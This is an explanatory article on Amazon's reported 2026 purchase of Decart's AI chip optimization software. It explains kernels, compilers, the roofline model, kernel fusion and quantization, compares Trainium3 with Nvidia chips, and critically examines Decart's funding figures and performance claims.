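# Amazon's October 2026 talks to buy Decart, and the agreement that followed

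## Decart and Amazon's chip business before the talks

On October 11, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, a three-year-old AI startup, for about $7 billion. On November 23, Amazon announced an agreement to buy Decart's optimization technology and hire its three founders along with their researchers and engineers. Amazon gave no price, the usual figure of about $7.5 billion is unconfirmed and comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, and the deal still needs regulatory clearance, as Dina reported in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (2026).

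Decart licenses software called the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), which makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on chips from several makers. It also builds its own video models. Amazon agreed to buy the software. According to Bloomberg's source, the deal does not include the models. Amazon designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Decart had worked with Amazon on those chips since 2025.

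### AI chips and the software written for them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). It does many thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary computer processor does comparatively few at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most widely used AI chips. Google makes its own, the TPU, and so does Amazon, whose main line is called Trainium.

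Companies use these chips for training and inference. In training, a program feeds a model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model for users, for example to answer a chatbot question or generate a frame of video. The developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request, so even a small gain in inference speed keeps saving money for as long as people use the model.

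Kernels and compilers are the software between the model and the chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation of the model, such as a matrix multiplication. *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026) describes kernels as fairly simple snippets of code that run across many of a chip's cores. A compiler translates a whole model into instructions for a particular chip and usually makes the model more efficient in the process.

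A kernel is simple, but writing a fast one is hard, which is why this software runs poorly on chips it wasn't written for. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each, for example, takes about 69 billion multiplications. An AI chip has plenty of multipliers, but getting the numbers to them is difficult because the chip's main memory is slow and the fast memory beside the multipliers holds only a small part of either matrix. So the kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, loads a few into the fast memory, and fetches the next ones while the multipliers are still busy. The right tile size depends on how much fast memory the chip has, how its multipliers are laid out and which number formats it can handle. Tiles that suit one chip may overflow the fast memory of another or leave half of its multipliers idle, in which case the code still gives correct answers but runs slowly.

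A kernel written for one maker's chips often does not run at all on another's, because each maker's chips have their own machine instructions. A Trainium chip cannot execute a kernel compiled for an Nvidia GPU, so someone has to rewrite the kernel, or at least recompile it with different tools, and then check that the model still gives the same results.

Nvidia has spent years making sure its customers seldom have to do this work. Its programming platform, CUDA, includes a way of writing kernels, compilers, and libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already tuned. Much of the world's AI software relies on CUDA, which produces code for Nvidia's chips. Goldman (2025), in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*, counted CUDA among Nvidia's biggest advantages. A company that wants to leave Nvidia may easily find a cheaper chip but then spend months getting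 its models to run well on it.

Most developers never use CUDA directly. They write in PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls the kernels for them. Schultz (2026), writing for Amazon in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, says 85 percent of AI researchers and developers work this way. Schultz acknowledges that moving to a new kind of chip used to mean rewriting and rechecking work that had taken months to perfect. In October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, which runs existing PyTorch code on Trainium after one configuration change. This removes much of the work of getting a model onto the chip. The model's speed on Trainium still depends on the underlying kernels and compiler, which Decart's engineers work on.

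### Annapurna Labs and Trainium

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power to other companies. Its chips come from Annapurna Labs, a startup with Israeli roots founded in 2011 by three veterans of the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom. Amazon bought Annapurna in 2015 for $350 million according to Goldman, or $375 million according to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026). Either price is roughly a twentieth of what Amazon is now reportedly paying for part of Decart.

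Annapurna's early chips for Amazon handled data storage, network traffic and routine computing. In 2018 it produced Graviton, a family of general-purpose processors. More than 90 percent of AWS customers were using Graviton by the time of Goldman's article in April 2025. Annapurna's first AI chip, Inferentia, appeared in 2019 and was designed for inference. Trainium followed in 2020 and handles both training and inference. Amazon unveiled Trainium2 in 2023 and launched Trainium3 in December 2025.

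Trainium3 was still the newest version on the market in November 2026, and Deutscher gives its speed as 2.52 petaflops, or 2.52 quadrillion operations a second, on eight-bit numbers. At that rate, the matrix multiplication described above, including its additions, would take about 55 millionths of a second if the kernel kept every multiplier busy throughout. Real kernels are slower, some of them much slower. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) presents compression hardware for Amazon's next chip that is meant to let models work with four-bit numbers without the usual loss of quality.

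Amazon keeps the chips in its own data centers, and customers use them by renting servers (Amazon, 2026).

The most obvious reason for Amazon to make its own chips is to save money. Nvidia's GPUs cost up to $40,000 each in early 2025, by Goldman's figures, and one data center may need tens of thousands of them. At that price, 20,000 would cost $800 million. Making its own chips also leaves Amazon less dependent on Nvidia and gives it something cheaper to rent out. In the spring of 2025, however, it was somewhat uncertain whether customers would want Amazon's chips. Analysts told Goldman that the chips tended to be a generation behind Nvidia's in performance, and Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, said that Inferentia and Trainium had so far done best in Amazon's internal use.

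In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked Annapurna to let it try Trainium. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, got access on a Friday, tried to put a few small neural networks on the chip, and found that some basic functions did not work correctly. He sent Annapurna a list of the faults, and Annapurna improved the system as the tests went on. By December 2024, Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, after optimization for Trainium2, ran 60 percent faster than its baseline. That figure comes from a company in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. Goldman does not specify the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better software and how much from the chip.

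### Decart's founders and first products

Decart, named after the philosopher Descartes, started in 2023. Its chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, earned his bachelor's, master's and doctorate in computer science in five years, with military service in between, at the Technion, Israel's technical university in Haifa. According to Huxiu's profile *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026), he was the youngest person to earn a doctorate there until his brother Orian broke the record.

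Moshe Shalev grew up in a Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, household in Bnei Brak, studied accounting while working as a butcher's assistant, and volunteered for the army at 23. He then spent 13 years in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's technical intelligence corps, where he built and led large AI infrastructure projects. He met Dean Leitersdorf, who was also serving there, in 2021, according to Contrary Research.

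Accounts differ on whether to count Orian Leitersdorf as a founder. CTech's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* and Fortune (2025) name only Dean Leitersdorf and Shalev. Amazon's statement of November 23, which Anadolu's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor* summarizes, also lists Orian Leitersdorf as a co-founder, as does most recent coverage.

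Decart first sold optimization software, the part of its business that Amazon now wants. The software grew partly out of Dean Leitersdorf's research as a student. According to Huxiu, Decart signed its first license, worth millions of dollars, when it was three months old. In a December 2024 interview, Leitersdorf called the software a cash cow, a by-product of his work on world models that had paid the bills while Decart operated in secret.

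Decart uses the term "world model" for a model that generates an environment, usually as video, and changes it in response to what a user or a machine does. The company made its public debut in October 2024 with a world model called Oasis, which looked like a video game. An ordinary game draws its images with a game engine, a hand-written program that keeps track of the map and the rules. Oasis instead used a model to generate each image in response to the player's key presses and mouse movements. Huxiu reports that Oasis had a million users within 72 hours and five million within a week. Those are remarkable numbers for a little-known company, but they count people who tried a novelty, and Decart has not disclosed how many customers pay for Oasis or how much it earns from them.

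A company that builds generated worlds has a technical reason to work on fast kernels too. Video at 30 frames a second gives a model about 33 milliseconds per frame. Few users mind if a chatbot pauses for half a second, but the same pause makes a game unplayable. To generate live video, the company therefore has to get unusual speed out of its chips, and once it can do that for its own models, it can sell the skill to others.

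For a while, the founders publicly aimed only at consumers. In August 2025, Leitersdorf showed Fortune a model that restyled live video of him, with a zombie mode, a steampunk mode and a "World of Wizards" in which pens turned into spell-casting beams of light. He wanted Decart to become a trillion-dollar company by building "a billion-user consumer app".

By May 2026 the pitch had changed. Decart now described itself as a builder of infrastructure for AI systems that respond with very little delay, and listed DOS as a product line beside two families of models:

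- Lucy edits live video as it plays. The version then on its way, Lucy 2.5, was for gaming, online shopping, streaming and advertising. A shopper could see herself on camera wearing a dress she had not bought, for instance. Decart disclosed details of the finished model in July 2026.
- Oasis had moved furthest from its origins. Leitersdorf's plans in 2024 had been for better games and for virtual and augmented reality. Oasis 3, which came out in June 2026, simulates physical surroundings for what the industry calls physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines. Decart's *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On* gives its intended fields as robotics, autonomous vehicles, manufacturing and drones.

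A robot developer can use such a simulation to produce training data without sending a real robot out to collect it. This is a more obvious business than a dreamlike game, but its customers are engineers, a very different market from the billion phones of the year before.

### Funding and the question of Amazon's stake

Decart raised money four times before the takeover talks. Huxiu covers the two 2024 rounds and CTech the August 2025 round, but neither outlet names a lead investor. Decart's own announcement of the May 2026 round does not give a valuation. Press reports, including *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart* (Dina, 2026), put the valuation at nearly $4 billion.

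| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (seed) | $21 million | none named | none given | Huxiu |
| December 2024 (Series A) | $32 million | none named | over $500 million | Huxiu |
| August 2025 | $100 million | none named | $3.1 billion | CTech |
| May 2026 | $300 million | Radical Ventures | nearly $4 billion | Decart for amount and lead; Dina for valuation |

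The first three amounts add up to $153 million, the total that SiliconANGLE (2025) gave after the August round. The fourth brings the sum to $453 million, which is consistent with Decart's "over $450 million".

The valuations are less certain. Decart's valuation rose about sixfold between December 2024 and August 2025, then by less than a third over the following nine months. According to Huxiu, the May figure includes the $300 million that investors had just put in. Without that money, they valued the existing business at no more than about $3.7 billion, at most a fifth above the August figure. Amazon's reported price of $7.5 billion is close to double the May valuation and covers less than the whole company.

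Nvidia joined the May round as a new investor after the founders turned down a higher offer from it. Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay also joined, and Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures returned. Individual investors included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Michael Eisner, the former head of Disney.

Some news sites reported that Amazon was among the investors. Israel National News reported in *Israeli startup Decart raises $300 million in funding round* that Nvidia and Amazon backed the round together. An early version of an article at Verdict, a business news site, listed Amazon first among the investors, but a later version has the same list without Amazon.

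According to Decart's announcement, Amazon was a paying customer in May 2026 and took no part in the funding round. The announcement named ten other investment firms and companies as participants. It called Amazon a "strategic customer" and described a commercial agreement with AWS and a joint sales effort. The mistake of counting Amazon as an investor is easy to understand, because the headline refers to tech leaders who are "Both Customers and Investors" and Amazon's name appears one sentence before the list of new investors. CTech and The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M* both got it right.

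The founders still hold about 64 percent of Decart's shares, according to Globes. Together with employees, they hold about 70 percent, and investors hold the rest.

### Customers, revenue and size

Decart has named few of its customers, but Amazon is one of them. Another is the online marketplace eBay, which is also an investor, according to JRJ's *60亿美元交易告吹！传Anthropic放弃收购以色列AI创企Decart AI* (2026). In the same article, Leitersdorf says that streamers on Twitch, TikTok and YouTube, including the performer CodeMiko, use Decart's technology in live broadcasts, and that advertising companies use it too. Decart said it had contracts for DOS with cloud providers, AI labs and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers, but did not name them.

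Sources disagree about Decart's size and location. Dina puts the headquarters in San Francisco, with a team in Tel Aviv, and Verdict calls Decart a US company. Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026) and Israel National News both place it in Tel Aviv. The accounts may differ because Decart has its formal headquarters in one country and many of its engineers in another. The Tel Aviv team was large enough that its location became a point of dispute when Anthropic sought to buy Decart for about $6 billion in the summer of 2026.

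Globes reports that Decart has "hundreds of employees". TMTPost's *Anthropic 放弃 60 亿美元收购 Decart 交易* puts the number at a little over a hundred, spread across Tel Aviv, San Francisco and New York, but that article is labelled as AI-generated, so Globes is the more reliable source.

Revenue is the largest gap in the public information about Decart. In May 2026 the company claimed to be earning "significant revenue" from DOS licenses, without giving a figure. It had still published none when the talks with Amazon came to light in October, and *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart* (Bishop, 2026) mentioned the missing figure in its headline. Investors in the funding rounds and prospective buyers that inspected Decart have presumably seen the accounts, but outsiders cannot compare any of the valuations with sales. Huxiu portrays DOS as the part of Decart that quietly made money while Oasis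 got the attention. This may well be true, but the only sum it cites is that first contract, worth an unspecified number of millions.

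## How Decart's software makes AI chips faster

Decart has never explained in detail how DOS works, as Deutscher pointed out when Amazon announced the deal. The company has named most of its techniques, though, and none of them is unusual. The multipliers on an AI chip are mainly what the customer is paying for, but they are idle much of the time, and all of the techniques address this problem.

### Why the multipliers sit idle

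Since a good kernel fetches numbers from main memory while the multipliers are working, the slower of the two jobs sets the time. *EfficientRollout* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models during training, uses this estimate:

time ≈ max(bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the main memory can deliver each second. Which of the two jobs is slower depends on the operation's arithmetic intensity, meaning the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs for each byte it moves. Engineers usually put the relationship in terms of speed and call it the roofline model:

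attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, this is a slope that rises to a flat ceiling. An operation on the slope is memory-bound, so faster multipliers would not speed it up. An operation under the flat part is compute-bound. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) explains that the slope meets the ceiling at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth.

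GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) gives Trainium3's memory bandwidth as 4.9 terabytes a second. To reach its peak of 2.52 petaflops, the chip must therefore do about 514 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, a high ratio known as the ridge point.

The earlier example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, is well above the threshold. It takes about 137 billion operations, counting additions, and the matrices and the result take up about 50 million bytes at one byte per number. If each number moves to or from main memory only once, the intensity is about 2,700 operations per byte. The memory traffic then takes 10 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 55, so the multipliers can stay busy.

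When a chatbot writes a reply, by contrast, it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip multiplies the model's matrices by a single column of numbers. The chip still reads all 17 million bytes of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix but does only 34 million operations with them, or two per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual figure as one to two. At two operations per byte, the roofline formula limits Trainium3 to 9.8 trillion operations a second, about 0.4 percent of its peak.

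The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip works on many users' replies together and uses each number it fetches for all of them. At two operations per byte per user, Trainium3 would need roughly 257 users to reach its ridge point. Batching suits a busy chatbot but suits live video much less well, because the next frame of a stream doesn't exist yet and the viewer will not wait while the chip collects a batch. Decart made this point about its own work in *Introducing Lucy 2*, a January 2026 post. It said that chip makers had designed mainly for total output, and that a strict time limit per frame exposes overheads that nobody notices in a large batch.

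The problem has been getting worse with newer hardware. *Compression Trinity* (2026) says that chip makers have raised arithmetic speed much faster than memory bandwidth, so with each generation a kernel has to do more arithmetic per byte moved to keep the chip's multipliers busy. Nvidia's H100 chip has faster arithmetic and more memory bandwidth than its A100, but its ridge point is also higher, and more of the work of writing replies stayed memory-bound.

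### Kernel tuning

The roofline is an upper limit, and real kernels fall short of it. For example, if a chip multiplies 128 columns at a time and a model has a matrix with 130, the kernel needs two passes, and the second uses only 2 of the 128 columns. This wastes nearly half of the chip's arithmetic capacity over the two passes. Kernels also lose time when they fetch a tile slightly too late, or give one core more work than the others, which then have to wait.

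Tuning means finding these losses and rewriting the kernel to avoid them. An engineer tries other tile sizes, changes the order of the fetches, splits the work differently, and times every version. On its product page, *DOS*, Decart describes tuning the kernels, the compilers and the runtime (the software that starts the kernels and manages memory while the model runs) so that "every core stays busy".

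Decart starts by measuring the chip with microbenchmarks, according to its January post. These are tiny programs that each measure how long a single operation takes, such as one read from fast memory. Its engineers use the results to build a model of the chip that is accurate to the clock cycle, the chip's smallest unit of time. They can then predict how fast a design will run before they build it.

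Decart also uses the predictions to redesign the AI model, a much bigger change than tuning. In the example above, the easiest fix is to build the model with 128 columns from the start. Decart can do this with Lucy and Oasis because it trains them itself. A customer with a finished model usually can't, since changing the shape of a matrix generally means training the model again. A company that only licenses DOS may therefore not get some of the speed Decart reports for its own models.

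### Fusing kernels

Kernel fusion combines several kernels into one so that the chip doesn't have to write results to main memory and then read them back.

Take an invented chip whose main memory moves 2 terabytes a second. The model has an array of numbers that fills 1 gigabyte, and it needs to double every number and then add one. With two separate kernels, the chip does the following:

1. The doubling kernel reads the array (1 gigabyte) and writes the doubled array (1 gigabyte).
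2. The adding kernel reads the doubled array (1 gigabyte) and writes the final one (1 gigabyte).

That makes 4 gigabytes of traffic, which takes 2 milliseconds. A fused kernel reads each number once, doubles it, adds one while it is still beside the arithmetic units, and writes the result. This cuts the traffic to 2 gigabytes and the time to 1 millisecond.

The fused kernel does the same amount of arithmetic as the two separate steps. If each number takes two bytes, the array holds half a billion numbers and the two steps need a billion operations. Fusion raises the intensity from 0.25 to 0.5 operations per byte, which doubles the attainable speed under the roofline formula. Both intensities are so low that memory traffic still limits the speed, so the saving grows as more steps are fused. With a third simple step, the separate version would take 3 milliseconds and the fused version would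 still take 1.

Real models contain many such chains. Modular, a company that makes AI software, gives an example in which a model multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The last two steps add almost no time if the kernel does them before it writes the product to memory.

Fusion also saves the time it takes to start a kernel, which is a few microseconds. If a video model ran 1,000 kernels per frame, and each took 5 microseconds to start while no other work was running, the starts would take up 5 of the 33 milliseconds available for the frame. There is usually a further delay between kernels, because the next one cannot begin until the slowest core has finished the previous one.

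A megakernel fuses all or a large part of a model into one kernel that starts once and keeps running. In its January post, Decart described megakernels as a way to reduce the time spent starting kernels and keep intermediate results close to the multipliers. Decart's *Lucy 2.5*, from July 2026, reports "more aggressive fusions and improved megakernels". The company has not published how much time either change saved.

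Published research gives some idea of the speedup to expect. *MPK* (2025) presents a compiler that builds megakernels automatically. Engineers had previously written one by hand for a small Llama model. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) reports that MPK's compiler reduced the time to run a model by a factor of up to 1.7. That is a substantial gain for software alone, but far smaller than the multiples in Decart's marketing.

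Megakernels are also hard to write correctly. When two kernels run one after the other, the second can rely on the first having finished. Inside a megakernel, the programmer has to enforce that order, and a mistake can leave two cores waiting for each other forever or let one read a result before another has written it. *AutoMegaKernel*, which is meant for AI agents that write kernels, therefore includes a checker that examines each schedule before the chip runs it. In a test on 7,160 schedules designed to fool the checker, it accepted no faulty ones.

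A bigger kernel is not always faster. In *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026), Nvidia engineers Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan looked for the best arrangement of kernels for two speech models and a small Llama model. They found that the best number of megakernels ranged from zero to four, depending on the model and the batch size. For one of the speech models, on an H100, keeping three specialized megakernels reduced the delay and increased the total output, even though the chip had to cross more boundaries between kernels. Someone therefore has to work out the best division into kernels for each model, and again when the number of users changes.

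### Compilers

Decart's May 2026 funding post lists "proprietary compilers" among the parts of DOS but does not describe them. An AI compiler typically groups the operations worth fusing, orders the work and assigns each array a place in memory before it produces instructions for the chip. Modular argues for automating this because AI frameworks contain thousands of operations, and no team can write and retune them all by hand for every chip.

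PyTorch and similar frameworks fuse neighbouring operations automatically by fixed rules, but according to *MPK*, existing compilers can fuse only small groups. The *MPK* compiler fuses larger groups by dividing each operation into tasks small enough for one core and recording which tasks depend on which results. A core can then start its share of the next operation as soon as its inputs are ready, while other cores are still finishing the previous one.

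As Deutscher noted, it is unclear whether Decart's compilers replace the ones chip makers supply. They might generate the chip's instructions themselves, or they might rearrange the model and pass it to Amazon's or Google's compiler for the last stage. The second approach would be far less work to maintain but would leave Decart dependent on tools it doesn't control.

### Quantization and skipped arithmetic

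Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. In the simplest four-bit form, the software picks a scale for a group of numbers, divides each number by it, and stores the result as a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, it stores 0.33 as 3, which the chip reads back as 0.3. This rounding introduces small errors, but the model takes up a quarter of the space it would with 16-bit numbers.

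Compilers for AI chips often reduce the number of bits used to store each number in a model. Deutscher cites the compiler that AWS supplies for Trainium as an example. Using fewer bits speeds up memory-bound work because the chip has less data to read. A language model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and Trainium3 needs about 29 milliseconds to read it all. If the chip has to read the whole model for every token, a single user gets at most 35 tokens a second. At four bits, the model fills 35 gigabytes and the limit rises to 140 tokens a second.

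Compute-bound work can benefit too, because many chips have circuits that multiply numbers with fewer bits faster. Decart's July post describes custom quantization for MXFP8, which uses eight-bit numbers, and Nvidia's NVFP4, which uses four-bit numbers. The company reports speedups of up to four times on compute-bound operations. It doesn't give the starting format, though a move from 16 bits to four would fit that figure. The whole model speeds up by less, because some of its operations are not compute-bound.

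In the same post, Decart describes how its software skips some arithmetic. Lucy spends most of its computing time on attention, the operation that compares each part of the video with the other parts. The software leaves out comparisons that make no useful difference to a given frame. Decart says that this does not reduce accuracy and that its July changes as a whole did not affect output quality. Both quantization and skipping can degrade a model, but the post has no measurements of quality with and without them.

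### Supporting three kinds of chip

Nearly all of this work is specific to the chip. *KernelSight-LM* observes that the same operation can be memory-bound on one chip and compute-bound on another, because each has its own peak speed and bandwidth. An engineer who moves a model to a new chip may need faster number formats for an operation that needed fusion on the old one.

Fast memory differs even more. Trainium3 has up to 32 megabytes of it per core, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. An Nvidia H100 has over a hundred smaller cores with about a quarter of a megabyte each, plus a larger cache that they share. A 4-megabyte tile therefore fits in a Trainium3 core but is about 16 times the size of an H100 core's fast memory. Engineers also write kernels in a different language for each company's chips: CUDA for Nvidia's GPUs, NKI for Amazon's Trainium and Pallas for Google's TPU.

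Sometimes a chip's software lacks a feature that the design relies on. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes an attempt to bring megakernels to an Apple M4 Pro. The prototype combined eleven operations from one block of a language model, and its results matched the originals bit for bit. But Apple's public programming tools provide no guaranteed way to start all the cores together and have them wait for one another, which this kind of megakernel needs. The experiment covered only one model on one chip, and the paper presents it as exploratory, but it is still a fair example of an idea that works well on Nvidia's hardware and suits another maker's poorly.

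To support Nvidia GPUs, Trainium and the TPU, Decart needs three sets of tuned kernels and three ways of producing instructions. It also has to choose number formats that each chip handles quickly, and test every model on all three, because chips that add numbers in a different order get slightly different results. It can reuse the model description, the tests, the tools for measuring a chip, and its earlier experience across chips. Decart calls DOS "hardware-agnostic", which is true of the product as a whole, but the tuned code inside it is closely tied to the chip it was written for.

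Developers usually need months to optimize a model for a new chip. Decart says DOS cuts this to a few weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026). This may matter more to customers than raw speed, because a company that can move its models in three weeks can rent whichever chip is cheapest at the time. If the move took six months, it would probably keep using its current chips. Decart has not said which models it moved, between which chips, or how many engineers it took. A model very similar to one Decart has already tuned should be much quicker to move than an unfamiliar one.

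The startup Gimlet Labs sells similar software. Its platform is supposed to move models between chips without the developer writing any code (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Decart runs a business on DOS, which is good evidence that the software works on more than one kind of chip. Cogito, its service for running other developers' open language models, started on Trainium and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a later version of its website also lists TPUs.

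### Decart's performance claims

Decart has published a lot of numbers about DOS. Most come without the information that would let another engineer check them.

| Claim | Compared with | Not disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times better cost efficiency | nothing named | model, chip, prices | Decart, May 2026 post |
| Live AI 8 times faster | "any comparable system on equivalent hardware" | the other systems, the hardware | Decart, May 2026 post |
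| Over 1,600 tokens a second for AI agents | an "industry average" of around 200 | model, chip, number of users | Decart, May 2026 post |
| 30 times more video frames a second on Trainium | "baseline" | model, what the baseline was | Decart, DOS page |
| 8 times more tokens a second on TPU | "baseline" | model, what the baseline was | Decart, DOS page |
| 1,500 tokens a second on the model gpt-oss 120b | nothing | chip, number of users | Decart, DOS page |
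| Up to 100 frames of live video a second | nothing | chip, number of streams | Decart, DOS page |

The hundredfold figure is the most striking and the least supported. Deutscher says it applies only to some neural networks, while Decart's post has no such restriction.

Software can't push a chip past its peak speed. If a model already runs at 40 percent of that peak, perfect software could make it at most 2.5 times faster without a change to the model or number format. A hundredfold speedup would require starting at 1 percent or less. The chatbot serving a single user starts that low, but a competent competitor would already have batched its users' requests. The thirtyfold gain on Trainium implies that either the baseline used under 4 percent of the chip's peak speed or Decart also changed the model.

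Cost efficiency is a looser measure than speed, so a hundredfold gain is easier to reach. Suppose Decart redesigned a model to need a fifth of the arithmetic, raised its use of the chip from 6 percent to 60, and moved it to a chip that rents for half the price. The cost would fall by a factor of 5 × 10 × 2, or 100. Each step would save money, but a customer who wanted to keep a finished model on the same chip would get only the tenfold saving from using the chip more fully. Decart's post credits the gain to a system that includes "hardware-aware model design", so Decart may well have combined savings in a similar way.

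Large speedup figures are common in this business. Nvidia advertises up to 20 times more tokens per Blackwell GPU from software alone, by combining NVFP4 with methods such as predicting several tokens at once and spreading a model's parts over many chips. A rival ten times as fast as Nvidia's baseline could still be only half as fast as Nvidia's best setup.

Decart's claims about how fast it runs language models depend heavily on the comparison it chooses. On various pages, the company says it is 14 times, eight times, about five times and up to three times faster than others. Its own speed varies much less, from a little over 1,000 tokens a second to 1,600. The fourteenfold figure comes from Decart's *Overview* of Cogito, which uses a comparison speed of about 70 tokens a second, published by the inference provider Together for models the size of Llama 70B. Decart's later Cogito page uses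 a "typical fast tier" of 200 tokens a second, which reduces the advantage to about five times. The DOS page's figure of up to three times is based on a comparison with unnamed "leading systems". That figure is probably the most useful to a buyer, who would be choosing among the leading systems.

The Llama comparison is also uncertain because Decart does not say which model reached 1,000 tokens a second. Llama 70B uses all of its 70 billion numbers for every token, while gpt-oss, which Cogito also offers, uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 117 billion. When memory is the bottleneck and the number format is the same, a gpt-oss token needs about a fourteenth of the memory traffic. If Decart's figure came from gpt-oss, the lighter model could in principle explain the entire fourteenfold gap without DOS.

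The video figures are also ambiguous. According to the DOS page, Lucy edits live video in under 40 milliseconds at up to 100 frames a second. At that rate a new frame comes out every 10 milliseconds, so if each frame takes close to 40 milliseconds, the system must be processing about four at once, which could belong to one stream or to several users' streams. A high frame rate therefore does not prove a short delay. In its July post, Decart promised 30 frames a second for Lucy 2.5.

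The DOS page also advertises live video for as little as $0.01 a second, or $36 an hour. Decart doesn't specify the resolution, or whether this is what it charges customers or what it pays for the chips. GeekRadar found similar gaps in Decart's comparison of Trainium with GPUs, which doesn't name the GPU or give enough detail about resolution, batching and output quality for anyone to repeat it.

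Anyone can test some of this by signing up for Cogito's standard service, sending it requests and timing the replies. However, the side-by-side race on Cogito's website is a simulation, and customers who want the tier that exceeds 1,000 tokens a second have to contact Decart's team.

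## Decart's models on Amazon's Trainium chips, 2025

Decart ran all of its models on Nvidia's GPUs until the summer of 2025, when an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference. Decart agreed to test Trainium, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*.

Decart's engineers began with Trainium2 and then moved to Trainium3, according to TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video AI capabilities* (2025). AWS made Trainium3 generally available on December 2, 2025. Decart had a video model running on it that week, so Amazon must have given the startup early access.

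Dean Leitersdorf described the two companies' joint work at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas, and Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Engineers from both companies moved Decart's models and the software around them onto Trainium. Decart then optimized the code in NKI, Amazon's language for writing kernels. Leitersdorf said the move went much faster than he had expected. Neither company has said how many engineers took part or who wrote what.

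His brother Orian, Decart's chief scientist, gave a more technical talk at the same event, which Kazuya also transcribed by machine. He said Decart had lost time on GPUs sending intermediate results to main memory and fetching them back. Trainium has a few large cores, each with a lot of fast memory, so Decart could keep those results beside the multipliers from start to finish. The chip also has separate circuits for passing data between cores, so the cores can exchange results without interrupting their arithmetic.

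Decart's models combine a language model that interprets the request, a video model that draws the picture, and an encoder that connects the two. These parts normally run one after another, but Decart wrote a megakernel that ran all three at once on a single chip.

### Trainium3 beside Nvidia's chips

AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives the specifications of a single Trainium3 chip. The table compares them with Nvidia's published figures for the H200, a widely used older chip, and the GPU in the GB300, the most advanced Nvidia system that AWS offered in December 2025.

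| | Trainium3 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia GB300, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on eight-bit numbers | 2.52 petaflops | about 2 petaflops | about 5 petaflops |
| Main memory | 144 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Chips in one system | up to 144 | usually 8 | 72 |

A single Trainium3 chip is slightly better than an H200 and about half as fast as Nvidia's best chip at the time. Nvidia's lead is wider in calculations with four-bit numbers.

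Amazon makes up the difference by connecting more chips. Its largest Trainium3 system, the UltraServer, fills two racks and has 362 petaflops of eight-bit arithmetic, about 20 terabytes of memory and roughly 700 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Nvidia's 72 GPUs together have about the same arithmetic speed and memory, but less bandwidth, at 576 terabytes a second. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) nicknamed Amazon's design an "Amazon Basics" version of Nvidia's GB200 rack, after Amazon's cheap house brand.

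Amazon has announced one newer product since, Trainium3SR, which it introduced on December 1, 2026. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reported that it pairs Trainium3 with a second chip built around very fast on-chip memory. Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, and the new chip generates the reply, which is slow, memory-bound work. Amazon's language model Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. Trainium3SR is so far available only to customers in a limited preview.

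Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon expects it to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). A year earlier, Amazon had promised at least six times the speed on four-bit numbers and three times on eight-bit ones.

### Why live video is hard

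With most video generators, a user types a prompt and waits two or three minutes for a ten-second clip, so generation takes 12 to 18 times as long as playback. Decart's models have to keep up with a camera, which at 30 frames a second sends a new frame about every 33 milliseconds.

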